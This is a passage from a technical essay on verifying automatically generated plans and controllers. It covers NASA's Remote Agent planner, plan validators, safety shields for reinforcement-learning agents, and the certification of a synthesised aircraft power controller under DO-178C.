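A plan consists of parallel timelines, such as one for the engine and one for the direction the probe faces. Each timeline is a sequence of activities and states, which have start and end times. A domain model describes the possible activities and the constraints on their timing and resources. Bernard and colleagues count 18 timelines and 48 sets of constraints in the Deep Space 1 model. The planner starts with a plan that contains only the goals and the probe's current state. It adds activities until the plan satisfies every constraint in the model, and when it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another choice.

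Remote Agent's planner was quite different from an LTL synthesis tool. A synthesis tool runs before the system does and produces a controller with a response to every input that the assumptions allow. Remote Agent's planner ran on board and produced a single plan for the situation at hand, covering up to several days. If a fault made the plan unworkable, the Executive put the probe into a safe idle state and requested a new plan, which took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. Nobody had proved that the planner would always succeed. It worked to a time limit and could fail to find a plan that existed, whereas a synthesis tool reports that a specification is unrealisable only when no controller can satisfy it.

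### What the search engine's code reveals

The planner's search code contains nothing about asteroids or ion engines, so NASA could reuse it on another mission by giving it a new domain model. Reading the code shows how the search backtracks, but not whether the probe will take its pictures before or after it runs its ion engine. The order depends on the goals, the starting state, the domain model and the search heuristics. It also depends on the turn times that the attitude control software supplies, and on the seed of a random number generator that settles some of the choices.

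To find out what the probe may do, an inspector has to read the domain model instead. Bernard and colleagues argue that engineers can understand and verify its flight rules much more easily than those in conventional flight software, where the rules are mixed with the control code. In one of their examples, the probe must face a constant direction while the engine is thrusting, and the engine must be on standby immediately before and after. That rule is easy to read, but the constraint language was restrictive, and engineers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints. A reader then has to put them back together, as with the lift whose parking rule appears in no single formula.

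### Finding faults with 289 tests

Smith and colleagues would have liked to prove that the domain model guaranteed the requirements, but they thought this was almost certainly undecidable in general, so they tested the planner instead. It had billions of possible inputs, which they reduced to 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the camera's state and the duration of turns. When a parameter had too many values to try them all, a test engineer picked a few by intuition.

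Smith and colleagues built one set of tests in which any two values of different parameters occurred together at least once, unless the combination was impossible. Such an all-pairs set can be small. Three on-off switches have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair: one with all the switches off, and three with exactly two switches on. When an all-pairs test fails, however, it is hard to tell which value caused the failure, so the team added tests that each changed a single parameter of a case known to work.

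Running and analysing the full suite of 289 tests took about six work-weeks, of which running the tests took only about half a day of staff time. More than half the effort went into updating and debugging the tests, mostly because the domain model, goals or interfaces had changed, and much of the rest went into finding out why tests had failed.

| Kind of fault | Found by the two systematic test sets | Found in other ways |
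|---|---|---|
| no plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 |
| incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| interface | 28 | 24 |
| planning engine | 27 | 30 |

Fifty-seven of these 193 faults were in the engine, so an inspector who read only the domain model would have missed them. More than half of the engine faults were found outside the systematic tests, some by chance during development.

One fault depended on a combination of three durations: how long the engine took to start, how long remained until the next picture-taking session, and how long the turn to the first asteroid took. An all-pairs test set doesn't have to contain every combination of three values, and the team found the fault by luck.

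The tests also stayed close to the goals the team expected to use in flight. Late in the project, operational constraints forced the team to shorten the main scenario from six days to two. Smith and colleagues write in one place that this change exposed no new bugs, and in another that the tighter schedule led to new cases in which the planner found no plan. Shortly before the flight, the team identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 more tests around them. Those tests revealed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail at only 0.5% of possible start times.

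The planner had no faults in flight, which is encouraging, but 35 hours of operation is a small sample. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of the planner's reliability. They knew of no way to measure how much of a planner's behaviour a test suite covers.

### Turning a constraint into a check

Checking thousands of plans by hand was impractical. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a program that checks each plan against the domain model. It loads the plan's activities into a database and uses queries to check them against every constraint. The constraints numbered more than 200, counting each smallest clause separately, and kept changing, so Feather and Smith also automated their translation into queries.

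One constraint concerns the engine's schedule, which consists of thrust segments and idle segments with no gaps between them. In the domain model, the constraint requires every idle segment to "meet" a thrust segment and to be "met by" one. An interval meets another if it ends exactly when the other starts. The translator splits this into two queries, so that a failure points to one half of the constraint. In standard notation, the query for the end of the idle segment is:

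∀x (Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ Meets(x, y)))

Suppose a plan contains these three segments:

| Segment | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| thrust | 0:00 | 12:00 |
| idle | 12:00 | 14:00 |
| thrust | 14:00 | 20:00 |

The program takes the idle segment as x and looks for a thrust segment that starts at 14:00. It finds one, so this half of the constraint holds, and the program reports that thrust segment as the justification. If the later thrust segment started at 14:05, the program would find no match and report an anomaly at that idle segment. The other query would still succeed, because a thrust segment ends at 12:00.

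The planning experts wanted the program to report more than a pass or a fail. A plan with no idle segments satisfies the constraint trivially, and the program reports this separately, much as the vacuity test did for arbiters that ignore their clients. If an idle segment runs to the end of the plan, the thrust segment that should follow it belongs to the next plan, so the program lists the check as deferred.

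Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. It requires no search, because the program only looks up whether the plan contains certain activities. But a translator can introduce errors. In Feather and Smith's printed example of a query, the variable y is missing from the part that should identify the thrust segment. Read literally, the query would accept any activity that starts when the idle segment ends, as long as the plan contains a thrust segment somewhere. This is probably a misprint, because they had tidied up the query for publication.

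To guard against such errors, they planted faults in good plans and checked that the program found them. They also compared the constraints that the program treated as applicable with those listed in the rationale that the planner attached to each plan, since any difference meant that one of the two was wrong.

### Errors that the planner and the checker share

A checker generated from the domain model can't find an error in that model. For example, the model lists thrusting as taking 2,416 watts. If the solar panels supplied 2,500 watts, the planner would have 84 watts left for other devices. If an engineer had typed 1,416 by mistake, the planner would calculate that 1,084 watts were left and could schedule devices that the panels can't power. The checker would use the same wrong figure and approve the plan.

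Feather and Smith report that real anomalies were rare, so when the checking program flagged many at once, its developer usually assumed he had misunderstood the constraint language. The plans therefore mostly conformed to the planner's model, and many of the 51 faults that led to incorrect plans were probably in that model.

Smith and colleagues saw little point in "validating the model against itself", so they wrote a small, separate set of requirements in first-order logic. Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of these requirements, and the checking program tested the plans against the logical versions. Engineers had split some of their original rules into separate constraints for the planner. Smith also wrote some of these rules as single queries in the database language, to test whether the constraints achieved what the engineers intended.

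These checks are more valuable because they don't start from the planner's own constraints. They still depend on people noticing missing requirements and on the English matching the logic. In the capture-the-flag experiments, English text was no easier to judge than formulas. Spacecraft engineers reviewing a short list of rules about their own machine probably do better, but Smith and colleagues call the approach "not foolproof".

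### The fault that occurred in flight

On the morning of 18 May, less than 24 hours into the experiment, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, traces the failure to the Executive, not the planner. Two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for a signal from the other.

A task in the Executive checked a counter for new events and, if there were none, slept until the next one. If an event arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it. A second task sent its next signal only after receiving one from the first, so neither could continue. The code needed a critical section to prevent other tasks from running between the check and the wait.

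JPL reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing this bug. It needed very unlikely timing, and ordinary tests don't control the timing. A model checker does explore the different orders in which tasks can run. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues had used the model checker SPIN on another part of the Executive. One of the properties they checked has the same form as the arbiter's request-and-response formula:

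G(property broken → F tasks informed)

SPIN found a run that violated the property because of the same kind of gap between a check and a wait. But after that study ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody ran a model checker on it before the flight. Shortly after it failed, Havelund and colleagues obtained the source code without being told where the error was. Part of the team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others modelled those lines and found the deadlock over a weekend.

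In the 1997 study, modelling about 3,000 lines of the Executive's code took 12 person-weeks, while the verification took about one week. The modellers left out details without proving that the simplified model would still contain every bug, although all the errors they found were real.

Checking the plan would not have prevented the failure in flight, because the plan was fine and the program carrying it out got stuck. Checking only the plan would also have missed the problem with the van that couldn't follow its planned turn. The team wrote a patch but did not send it to the probe, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault very unlikely to recur. Instead, they ran a six-hour scenario on 21 May to complete the remaining 30% of the objectives.

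### Independent plan validators

Feather and Smith's checker worked only with Remote Agent's constraint language. In 2004 Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published VAL, a validator for plans in PDDL, the standard language of planning competitions. VAL steps through a plan from any planner, checking that each action's conditions hold when the action starts and that the plan reaches the goal. Researchers now also use VAL to check plans written by language models, whose way of producing a plan is even harder to follow than a search algorithm's.

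A validator can have bugs too. In 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich presented a validator with a machine-checked proof that it correctly applies a formal definition of PDDL. The proof removes most of the worry about errors like the missing y, but the validator would still accept the wrong power figure.

Other researchers worked on the domain models themselves. The programme of the 2005 ICAPS *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* includes a paper on tools for inspecting such models and another on validating the software agent aboard NASA's EO-1 satellite.

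### Comparing a plan with the one the user expected

A valid plan can still puzzle the person who has to approve it. An operator might ask why the probe stops its engine before taking a picture instead of continuing to thrust. In 2017 Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni proposed answering questions like this with a contrastive explanation, which compares the plan with the alternative the user had in mind. To find that alternative, a program adds the user's suggestion as a constraint and runs the planner again.

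For this question, the planner would find no plan, because the Deep Space 1 model forbids taking pictures while thrusting. That rule could then serve as the explanation. If the user's suggestion led to a valid plan that used more power or achieved fewer goals, the explanation would be the difference between the two plans. If the new plan were just as good, the operator would learn that the planner had chosen arbitrarily. The coverage test serves the same purpose for a controller.

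An earlier version of this idea appeared when NASA tested Remote Agent. Smith and colleagues cite work by Steve Chien in which a planner that could not find a plan ignored the problematic constraints and produced a flawed one. Analysts diagnosed the problem faster when they had the flawed plan to examine.

Contrastive questions can reveal errors that a validator can't. If an engineer had made a constraint too strict, the explanation would give it as the reason for rejecting a good alternative, and the operator could object. She may also notice a missing rule if she is told that both plans are equally good but knows that one of them is dangerous. But she has to ask the right question, and with the wrong power figure, the plan might look ordinary and she would have no reason to suggest another.

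The answers also depend on the search, because Remote Agent's planner could run out of time even when a plan existed. A failed attempt to follow the user's suggestion would therefore not prove the suggestion impossible. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's processor, so an operator could have asked only a few questions a day, although a faster computer on the ground would have helped.

Another approach, which Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2017, assumes that the user is puzzled by a plan because her picture of the domain differs from the planner's model. The program looks for a small set of corrections to her picture that would make the plan seem reasonable. This suits a user who has missed a change on the spacecraft. But the approach assumes that the planner's model is right, which is what an inspector is supposed to check. The list of differences would still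 be useful to her if she treated each one as a possible error in either model. Somebody would also first have to write down what she believes, so that the program could compare it with the planner's model.

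## Safety filters synthesised for learned agents

Someone inspecting Remote Agent could at least read the domain model behind its plans. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning, like the one that drove the taxi, has nothing comparable to read. An engineer can instead place a small synthesised controller, called a shield, between the network and the world. The shield checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that would break a safety requirement or make it impossible to rule out a later violation.

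Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and others proposed shields for reactive systems in 2015. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning, where agents are most likely to act dangerously while still learning.

### From requirements to safe actions

The synthesis tool needs a set of safety requirements in LTL and a finite model of the agent's environment. The requirements exclude liveness, because no single action ever violates a liveness requirement. The model only needs to describe what matters for safety. It must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more.

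The tool turns the requirements into an automaton that enters an error state as soon as one of them is violated. It then combines this automaton with the model to make a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses actions. Working backwards, as in the lift game, it finds all the positions from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. In each of these positions, an action is safe if it is certain to lead to another such position.

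Ordinary synthesis would pick one safe action per position, but a shield keeps all of them, as do lookup tables that list every permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield restricts the agent no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if the model allows some course of events in which that action leads to a violation whatever the agent does next.

In a made-up example, a robot on a three-by-three grid moves to a neighbouring cell at every step and must never enter the middle cell of the right-hand column. The centre cell is icy, so a robot trying to leave it may slide to the right, whichever direction it chose.

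The tool starts with the eight cells that aren't forbidden. In the first pass it removes the centre, because from there the environment can always send the robot into the forbidden cell. In the second pass it finds that each of the seven remaining cells has a move that stays within the seven, so it stops. The shield consists of these moves:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
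| Top row | right, down | left, right | left |
| Middle row | up, down | (ice) | (forbidden) |
| Bottom row | up, right | left, right | left |

The shield blocks five moves. Two lead straight into the forbidden cell, and the other three lead onto the ice, which the requirement doesn't mention.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before it chooses. In the top middle cell, the agent could pick only left or right. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and intervenes only if the choice is unsafe. If the agent picks down, the shield substitutes a safe move that the tool fixed in advance.

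The requirement doesn't determine which safe move the shield should substitute. Suppose the robot's goal is the bottom right cell, and its trained network picks down in both the top middle and the top right cell. If the shield replaces down with right in the top middle cell, the robot moves to the top right. There the network picks down again, and the shield replaces it with left, the only safe move. The robot then goes back and forth between the two cells forever. It never enters the forbidden cell, so the shield is correct. If the shield had substituted left in the top middle cell, the robot would at least have reached the side of the grid that has a safe way down.

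To make such substitutions less arbitrary, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that is already trained, while a preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list of actions.

### Experiments in 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in several small simulations:

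| Setting | Requirements | Synthesis time | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | never hit a wall, never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid | never hit a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, best route found in only one configuration |
| car driving round a block | never hit a wall | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
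| hot-water tank | never overflow or run dry, keep each valve setting for three seconds | under 1 s | best policy found sooner |
| Atari game *Seaquest* | surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | not given | no violations, similar scores |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the 15 × 9 grid, the agent that found the best route ranked three actions and wasn't penalised for unsafe choices. Shielded agents that ranked only one action, or received penalties, found a worse route.

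At least in the grids, the agent learns faster because, when the shield corrects an action, it can learn about both the rejected action and its replacement in a single step. But the models for both grids were exact, and real environments can rarely be modelled exactly. In *Seaquest*, the network received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure these, and the proof doesn't cover measurement errors.

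### Shields that tolerate a small risk

Nine years later, most people who train agents still didn't use shielding. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this mainly to a lack of software and the difficulty of writing the models. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects shield synthesis to the standard interface for training agents.

The shields can also work with probabilities. The tool calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user chooses. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

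In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south depending on the tile's tilt. The test compared agents trained with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and an agent trained without a shield, averaging five runs of each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another test, an adversary tried to catch the agent, and the shield had a threshold of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and avoid capture, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

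The threshold applies to each action separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the ice in the made-up grid makes the robot slide into the forbidden cell with a probability of 0.1. If the robot doesn't slide, it can leave safely, so stepping onto the ice has a risk of 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 would block the step, but 0.1 would allow it every time. After ten crossings, the probability that the robot has entered the forbidden cell is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An inspector who reads "threshold 0.1" could easily mistake it for the overall probability of an accident.

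*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) presents a shield with a strict guarantee for both training and later use, provided that the probabilities relevant to safety are known.

TempestPy currently stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. It generates the model automatically for the grid worlds that come with the library. For any other environment, the user has to write the model in PRISM, a modelling language that few people in reinforcement learning know.

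### What an inspector gains

An inspector who cares only about the stated requirements doesn't have to understand a shielded network, because the shield's proof depends on the requirements and the model, not on how the agent works. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* that one shield can serve several versions of an agent and usually takes less computation than verifying a network. A team could therefore retrain its network every week without repeating the safety proof, as long as the requirements and the model stayed the same.

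A shield does less than most of the controllers in the earlier cases, where the synthesised part did the whole job, so it can be much smaller. This is an advantage, but a shield is still a synthesised controller, and someone has to work out why it blocked an action and whether its model is right.

### Why the shield blocked an action

The water tank in the 2017 example holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or not. The shield enforces two thresholds that don't appear in the requirements. It won't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

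An engineer can work out where these thresholds come from. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres and nothing flows out, those three seconds can add 6 litres and fill the tank, but the level must stay below 100. Similarly, closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later. However, the shield contains only the result of this reasoning, extracted from a game with 602 states. With more requirements, the reasoning would be much harder to reconstruct.

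In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) say that a shield's decisions are often about as hard to interpret as those of the learned system it protects. While the agent is running, their method builds decision trees for the current situation that show which actions the shield allows and why it classifies the others as unsafe. They report that these trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

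Small local trees suit an operator who wants to know why the valve didn't open just now, but they are less useful to an inspector who has to approve the shield for every situation. A tree for the tank might test only whether the level is above 93 litres, so the reader would still have to work out why 93 is the limit.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose the water pressure is higher than the engineer thought, and up to 3 litres flow in per second. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102 litres. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumed a slower inflow.

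The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so the game counts as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. If the level rises by 3 litres in one second, the shield can no longer lose the game, and it permits every action from then on. The same problem occurs with GR(1) controllers that behave arbitrarily once an assumption fails. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such an observation proves the model wrong. An engineer could therefore use it to sound an alarm or shut the valve, but the published construction does neither.

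Errors can also arise when the agent's observations are converted into a state of the model. TempestPy requires the user to write the function that does this. If the function swaps the robot's row and column, the shield looks up the safe actions for the wrong cell. The library avoids this risk in its own grid worlds by generating the model from the environment.

### Explaining why no shield exists

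If a shield's specification is unrealisable, the tool can't build the shield. The reason is harder to find when the requirements involve numbers instead of true-or-false signals. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues developed shields for such requirements. In their running example, the environment sets an integer x and the agent sets an integer y:

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. At the later step, the first rule requires y to be greater than 9, and the second requires it to be at most 10. If the agent proposes 11 for y, the shield changes it to 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

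Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, start from a similar specification for which no shield exists:

G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

To find out why, the method searches for a short sequence of inputs that defeats every possible shield. The first search covers only one step. The requirement y > 1 applies to the step after that, so the method ignores it for now. Whatever x is, the agent can choose a y below it, so the search finds no such sequence.

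The method then makes two copies of the variables, one for each step, and asks a solver:

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁: the two steps violate the specification

The solver returns x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2. The first input requires y to be greater than 1 at the second step, and the second requires it to be less than 2, which is impossible for an integer. This explanation consists of two numbers, whereas the environment's full strategy is a state machine, like the counterstrategies the Spectra students received.

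It also makes the repair easy to see. If the engineer changes y < x to y ≤ x, the agent can always answer 2. She could also let y be any real number, and then 1.5 would always work. The solver doesn't suggest either change, and she has to decide which one fits the machine.

Because there are infinitely many integers, the method can also sort them into cases before it searches. Here the cases are x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2. The search can leave out x > 2, because the environment restricts the agent more by choosing x = 2. The search then uses only true-or-false variables, and afterwards the method picks a number for each case, such as 1 for x < 2.

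Some unrealisable specifications have no fixed sequence of this kind, so the environment has to react to what the agent does. The method can also search for these conditional explanations, and a long enough search will find one for any unrealisable safety specification. An unconditional search that finds nothing doesn't show whether the specification is realisable.

Conditional searches took much longer than unconditional ones when Rodríguez and colleagues tested two versions of each of eight industrial benchmarks. With case-sorting, an unconditional search over 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds, plus 3 to 7 seconds to sort the cases. The direct route took 11 to 19 seconds, so the two routes were about equally fast overall. A conditional search with case-sorting took between six minutes and an hour and a half for 10 steps, which cover two seconds of operation at five steps per second. For 20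 steps, it gave no result in half the tests.

They also describe a drone that has to reach a goal without entering danger zones while wind pushes it around. Its developers had already trained the drone when they found that their shield specification was unrealisable. In the unconditional explanation, the wind was so strong that the drone would hit an obstacle whatever it did. This is plausible in the simulator, where the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 along each axis per step, while the wind can push it by up to 0.6. In the conditional explanation, the wind changed direction between steps, which Rodríguez and colleagues consider unrealistic.

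These explanations suggest different repairs. The developers could assume a weaker wind, or one that can't reverse so suddenly. Either assumption might make the specification realisable, but somebody would have to check it against wind measurements from where the drone will fly. The paper illustrates the drone's explanations with drawings and measures the method's running time, but it doesn't test whether the method helps engineers repair specifications faster.

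### The agent behind the shield

A shielded agent may be unsafe without its shield, even after long training without violations. When a post-posed shield corrects an action, the training program must assign a reward to the agent's original choice. It can penalise that choice, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the finished policy may still contain unsafe actions. It can also give the rejected action the reward earned by its replacement. The best policy may then include unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

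The type of shield also affects what an inspector can learn about the agent. A post-posed shield can log every correction, showing how often the agent tried something unsafe and in which situations. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so a clean log doesn't show what the agent would have done without the shield.

The proof also doesn't cover anything outside the requirements. The shield for the 2017 car guaranteed only that the car wouldn't hit a wall. The car was also supposed to drive clockwise round the block, but that depended entirely on the rewards, and a car circling the wrong way would still have met the guarantee.

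## An aircraft power controller and the demands of certification

An aviation authority must accept the evidence for an airliner's software before the aircraft may carry passengers, so a synthesised controller would have to satisfy an auditor as well as its specification. In *Specification and Synthesis of Reactive Protocols for Aircraft Electric Power Distribution* (2015), Xu, Topcu and Murray synthesised a controller that keeps essential equipment powered when generators fail. Nuzzo, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Contract-Based Methodology for Aircraft Electric Power System Design* (2013) that engineers usually build such controllers by making small changes to existing designs.

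### Four generators and ten switches

In the case study, four generators (G1 to G4) each supply one AC bus (B1 to B4). A bus is a conductor that feeds a group of devices. B1 and B4 are essential buses, which supply equipment such as the flight controls. Two rectifier units turn AC into DC for two more buses, B5 and B6. The controller operates ten contactors, which are heavy-duty switches. C1 to C4 connect the generators to their buses, C5 to C7 link neighbouring AC buses, and the rest serve the DC side.

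| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| never connect generators 1 and 3 in parallel | G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₅ ∧ c₆ ∧ c₃) |
| disconnect generator 1 if it fails | G(¬g₁ → ¬command₁) |
| never leave B1 without power for more than three steps | G(¬b₁ → next θ = θ + 1) ∧ G(b₁ → next θ = 0) ∧ G(θ ≤ 3) |

Here c₁ is true when C1 is closed, g₁ when generator 1 is healthy, and b₁ when B1 has power. command₁ is true when the controller orders C1 to close, though C1 may take a few steps to do so. The counter θ records how long B1 has been without power.

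Two AC generators with mismatched frequencies or voltages can damage the system if they feed the same bus. The controller must therefore open one contactor before it closes another, and the bus loses power in between. The usual limit on this interruption is 50 milliseconds. *Design, Specification, and Synthesis of Aircraft Electric Power Systems Control Logic* (Xu, 2013) gives typical times of 10 to 20 milliseconds for a contactor to open and 15 to 25 to close. In the slowest case, that leaves the controller 5 milliseconds to detect the fault and choose a new route.

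The resulting controller has 2,049 states and took 258 seconds to synthesise. In the published sample run, generator 1 fails at step 2, C1 opens at step 4, and B1 has power again at step 5. Every other contactor in this run acts instantly, so the controller could apparently have restored power one step sooner, but it used all three steps the formula allows. B3 stays without power for five steps because no formula protects it.

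Much of the size comes from measuring time. Xu varied the number of counters in a simpler model with four AC buses and no DC side. With an allowance of five clock ticks per counter, the results were:

| Counters | States | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 1.7 s |
| 2 | 224 | 2.1 s |
| 3 | 7,180 | 160 s |
| 4 | 93,386 | 4,778 s |

To get these numbers, Xu had to add a requirement that the buses keep differing in whether they have power. Without it, the tool produced a controller that switched all the buses on and off together, and adding counters did not change the controller's size.

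Synthesising a controller is much easier when the model leaves out time. *SAT-based Distributed Reactive Control Protocol Synthesis for Boolean Networks* (2016) models only the steady state after each failure, and its method found a distributed controller for an aircraft power network in 42 seconds. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) models real time and requires the controller to disconnect a failed generator within 20 milliseconds.

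### Failures that the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that at least one generator and one rectifier unit are healthy at every step, and that a failed generator stays failed. It also assumes that contactors and buses never fail and that the sensors are perfect.

An auditor would want to know how likely these assumptions are to fail. In *A Domain-Specific Language for Reactive Control Protocols of Aircraft Electric Power Systems*, Xu, Ozay and colleagues (2014) list a requirement that the probability of failure during a mission stay below 10⁻⁹. Xu's thesis derives the failure assumptions from such a target by leaving out any combination of faults rarer than the target. But in one of the thesis's examples, a rectifier unit fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. If two such units fail independently, the probability that both fail is 4 × 10⁻⁸, forty times the limit, so it would not be safe to assume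 that at least one is always working.

This assumption determined whether the controller kept working on a tabletop model of a power system. Rogersten, Xu and colleagues describe the model in *An Aircraft Electric Power Testbed for Validating Automatically Synthesized Reactive Control Protocols*. It used batteries with inverters as generators and small relays as contactors. When both rectifier units fail, the 16-state controller enters a state with no successors and the whole system stops, although both generators still work. Splitting the controller into an AC part and a DC part avoids this, because the AC part keeps running.

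The tabletop model also showed that a step in the logic can differ greatly from a step in hardware. The controller satisfied the specification, which required every bus to have power at every step. But one control cycle with a switching command took about 304 milliseconds, so the controller could not meet the 50-millisecond limit. In ten tests, a bus lost power for between 233 and 415 milliseconds after a fault, which was within the limit of about 470 milliseconds that Xu calculated for this hardware.

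Xu and colleagues split the 2,049-state controller by dividing the network into a left and a right half. With no power interruptions allowed, this gave two controllers of about 120 states each in five seconds. The right half has to supply the left whenever both left generators fail, so its controller assumes that at least one of the two right generators is healthy and that the right rectifier unit never fails. The original assumption required only that any one of the four generators and either rectifier unit worked. The theorem that justifies the split requires the original assumption to imply the new ones, which it doesn't. The pair of controllers is therefore proven only for a milder set of failures.

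A requirement may also be missing from the undivided version. Xu and colleagues want both DC buses to have power at every step, G(b₅ ∧ b₆), but their list of formulas used for synthesis ends just before this one. With a delay on C1, no controller could satisfy it. Suppose the right rectifier unit has failed, so the DC buses depend on B1. Generator 1 can fail while C1 is closed, leaving B1 without power until C1 opens, and the other three generators can fail together while C1 is open, leaving B1 without power until C1 closes. The omission may be a mistake in the write-up, but an auditor would have to ask which requirements the 2,049 states satisfy.

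### What DO-178C requires

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA published in December 2011. It lists objectives for which the developer must produce evidence, but doesn't prescribe a way of programming. The number of objectives depends on how serious a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71. Software that controls the power supply to the flight controls would probably be at or near that level.

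Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developer must link each system requirement to software requirements, then to the code and the tests, and must be able to follow the links in both directions. The five requirements in the 2014 slides show how this would begin:

| Requirement in English | What represents it in the formal version |
|---|---|
| no AC bus takes power from two AC sources at once | formulas that forbid closed paths between generators |
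| AC loads get 115 ± 5 V at 400 Hz, DC loads 28 ± 2 V | nothing, since a bus in the model either has power or doesn't |
| buses take power according to priority tables | none of the building blocks listed |
| no AC bus is without power for more than 50 ms | a counter, but only for essential buses |
| the probability of failure stays below 10⁻⁹ | assumptions about which components can fail |

Such gaps are easy to find in the formal version. The priority tables rank the generators for each bus, a choice the formulas leave open. Xu notes that engineers usually write these tables by hand or copy them from older aircraft, and that the tables often contradict one another. Writing the tables as strict requirements would let a synthesis tool expose these contradictions.

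Tracing backwards, from a state to the requirement that explains it, is much harder. A reviewer who picks one of the 2,049 states will usually find that several formulas and a choice by the tool produced it together. Annotated transitions like those of the early Lego forklift controller help, and Shahar Maoz and Yaniv Sa'ar published a method for two-way tracing in 2013. But neither can trace a free choice by the tool to a requirement, because no requirement determined it.

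Under DO-178C, the developer must record any behaviour that goes beyond the higher-level requirements as a derived requirement and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Leaving B1 without power for one step longer than necessary seems to be such behaviour. A programmer who did this on purpose could record it, but a synthesis tool doesn't list its choices. A skeleton like the arbiter's would provide part of that list.

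The standard also requires tests with abnormal inputs. A controller that stops when both rectifier units fail would do badly in these tests, even though it satisfies its specification. The engineer would have to write requirements for what happens after an assumption fails, or add a hand-written fallback.

Finally, the tests must come from the requirements, and the developer must measure how much of the code they exercise. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. The code for a small two-generator controller contains the decision "gen1 = 1 and gen2 = 1". Three cases are enough to test it: both generators healthy, and each one failed alone. For the 2,049-state controller, the tests would have to reach every state and every branch. A program could generate them from the automaton, but that would defeat the purpose, which is to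 expose code that no requirement explains.

### How the supplements change the task

DO-330, published at the same time, covers tool qualification. A developer has to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody checks its output. The requirements for a tool that writes level A code are about as strict as those for level A software. They are much less strict for a tool that only checks software, because it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

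DO-333 allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Synthesis fits these requirements well in some ways, because its formulas have an exact meaning and a successful run shows that they don't conflict under the assumptions. The developer must still run some tests on the actual hardware, and those tests would have revealed the 304-millisecond cycle.

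If formal analysis replaces testing, DO-333 also replaces the usual measurement of code coverage with other checks. One is that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify the output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. The power specification fails this check because it leaves open which of several healthy generators supplies a bus. The check is close to the test for free outputs described earlier, and it is much stricter than realisability. To pass it, the engineer would have to add the priority tables and a rule for every remaining choice, and the specification would then determine the controller almost completely. Synthesis would lose much of its convenience, but an auditor should probably want this for a power system. Somebody would still have to read the formulas to judge whether the specified outputs are right, which people do poorly without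 help.

### Trusting the tool, a second tool or a certificate

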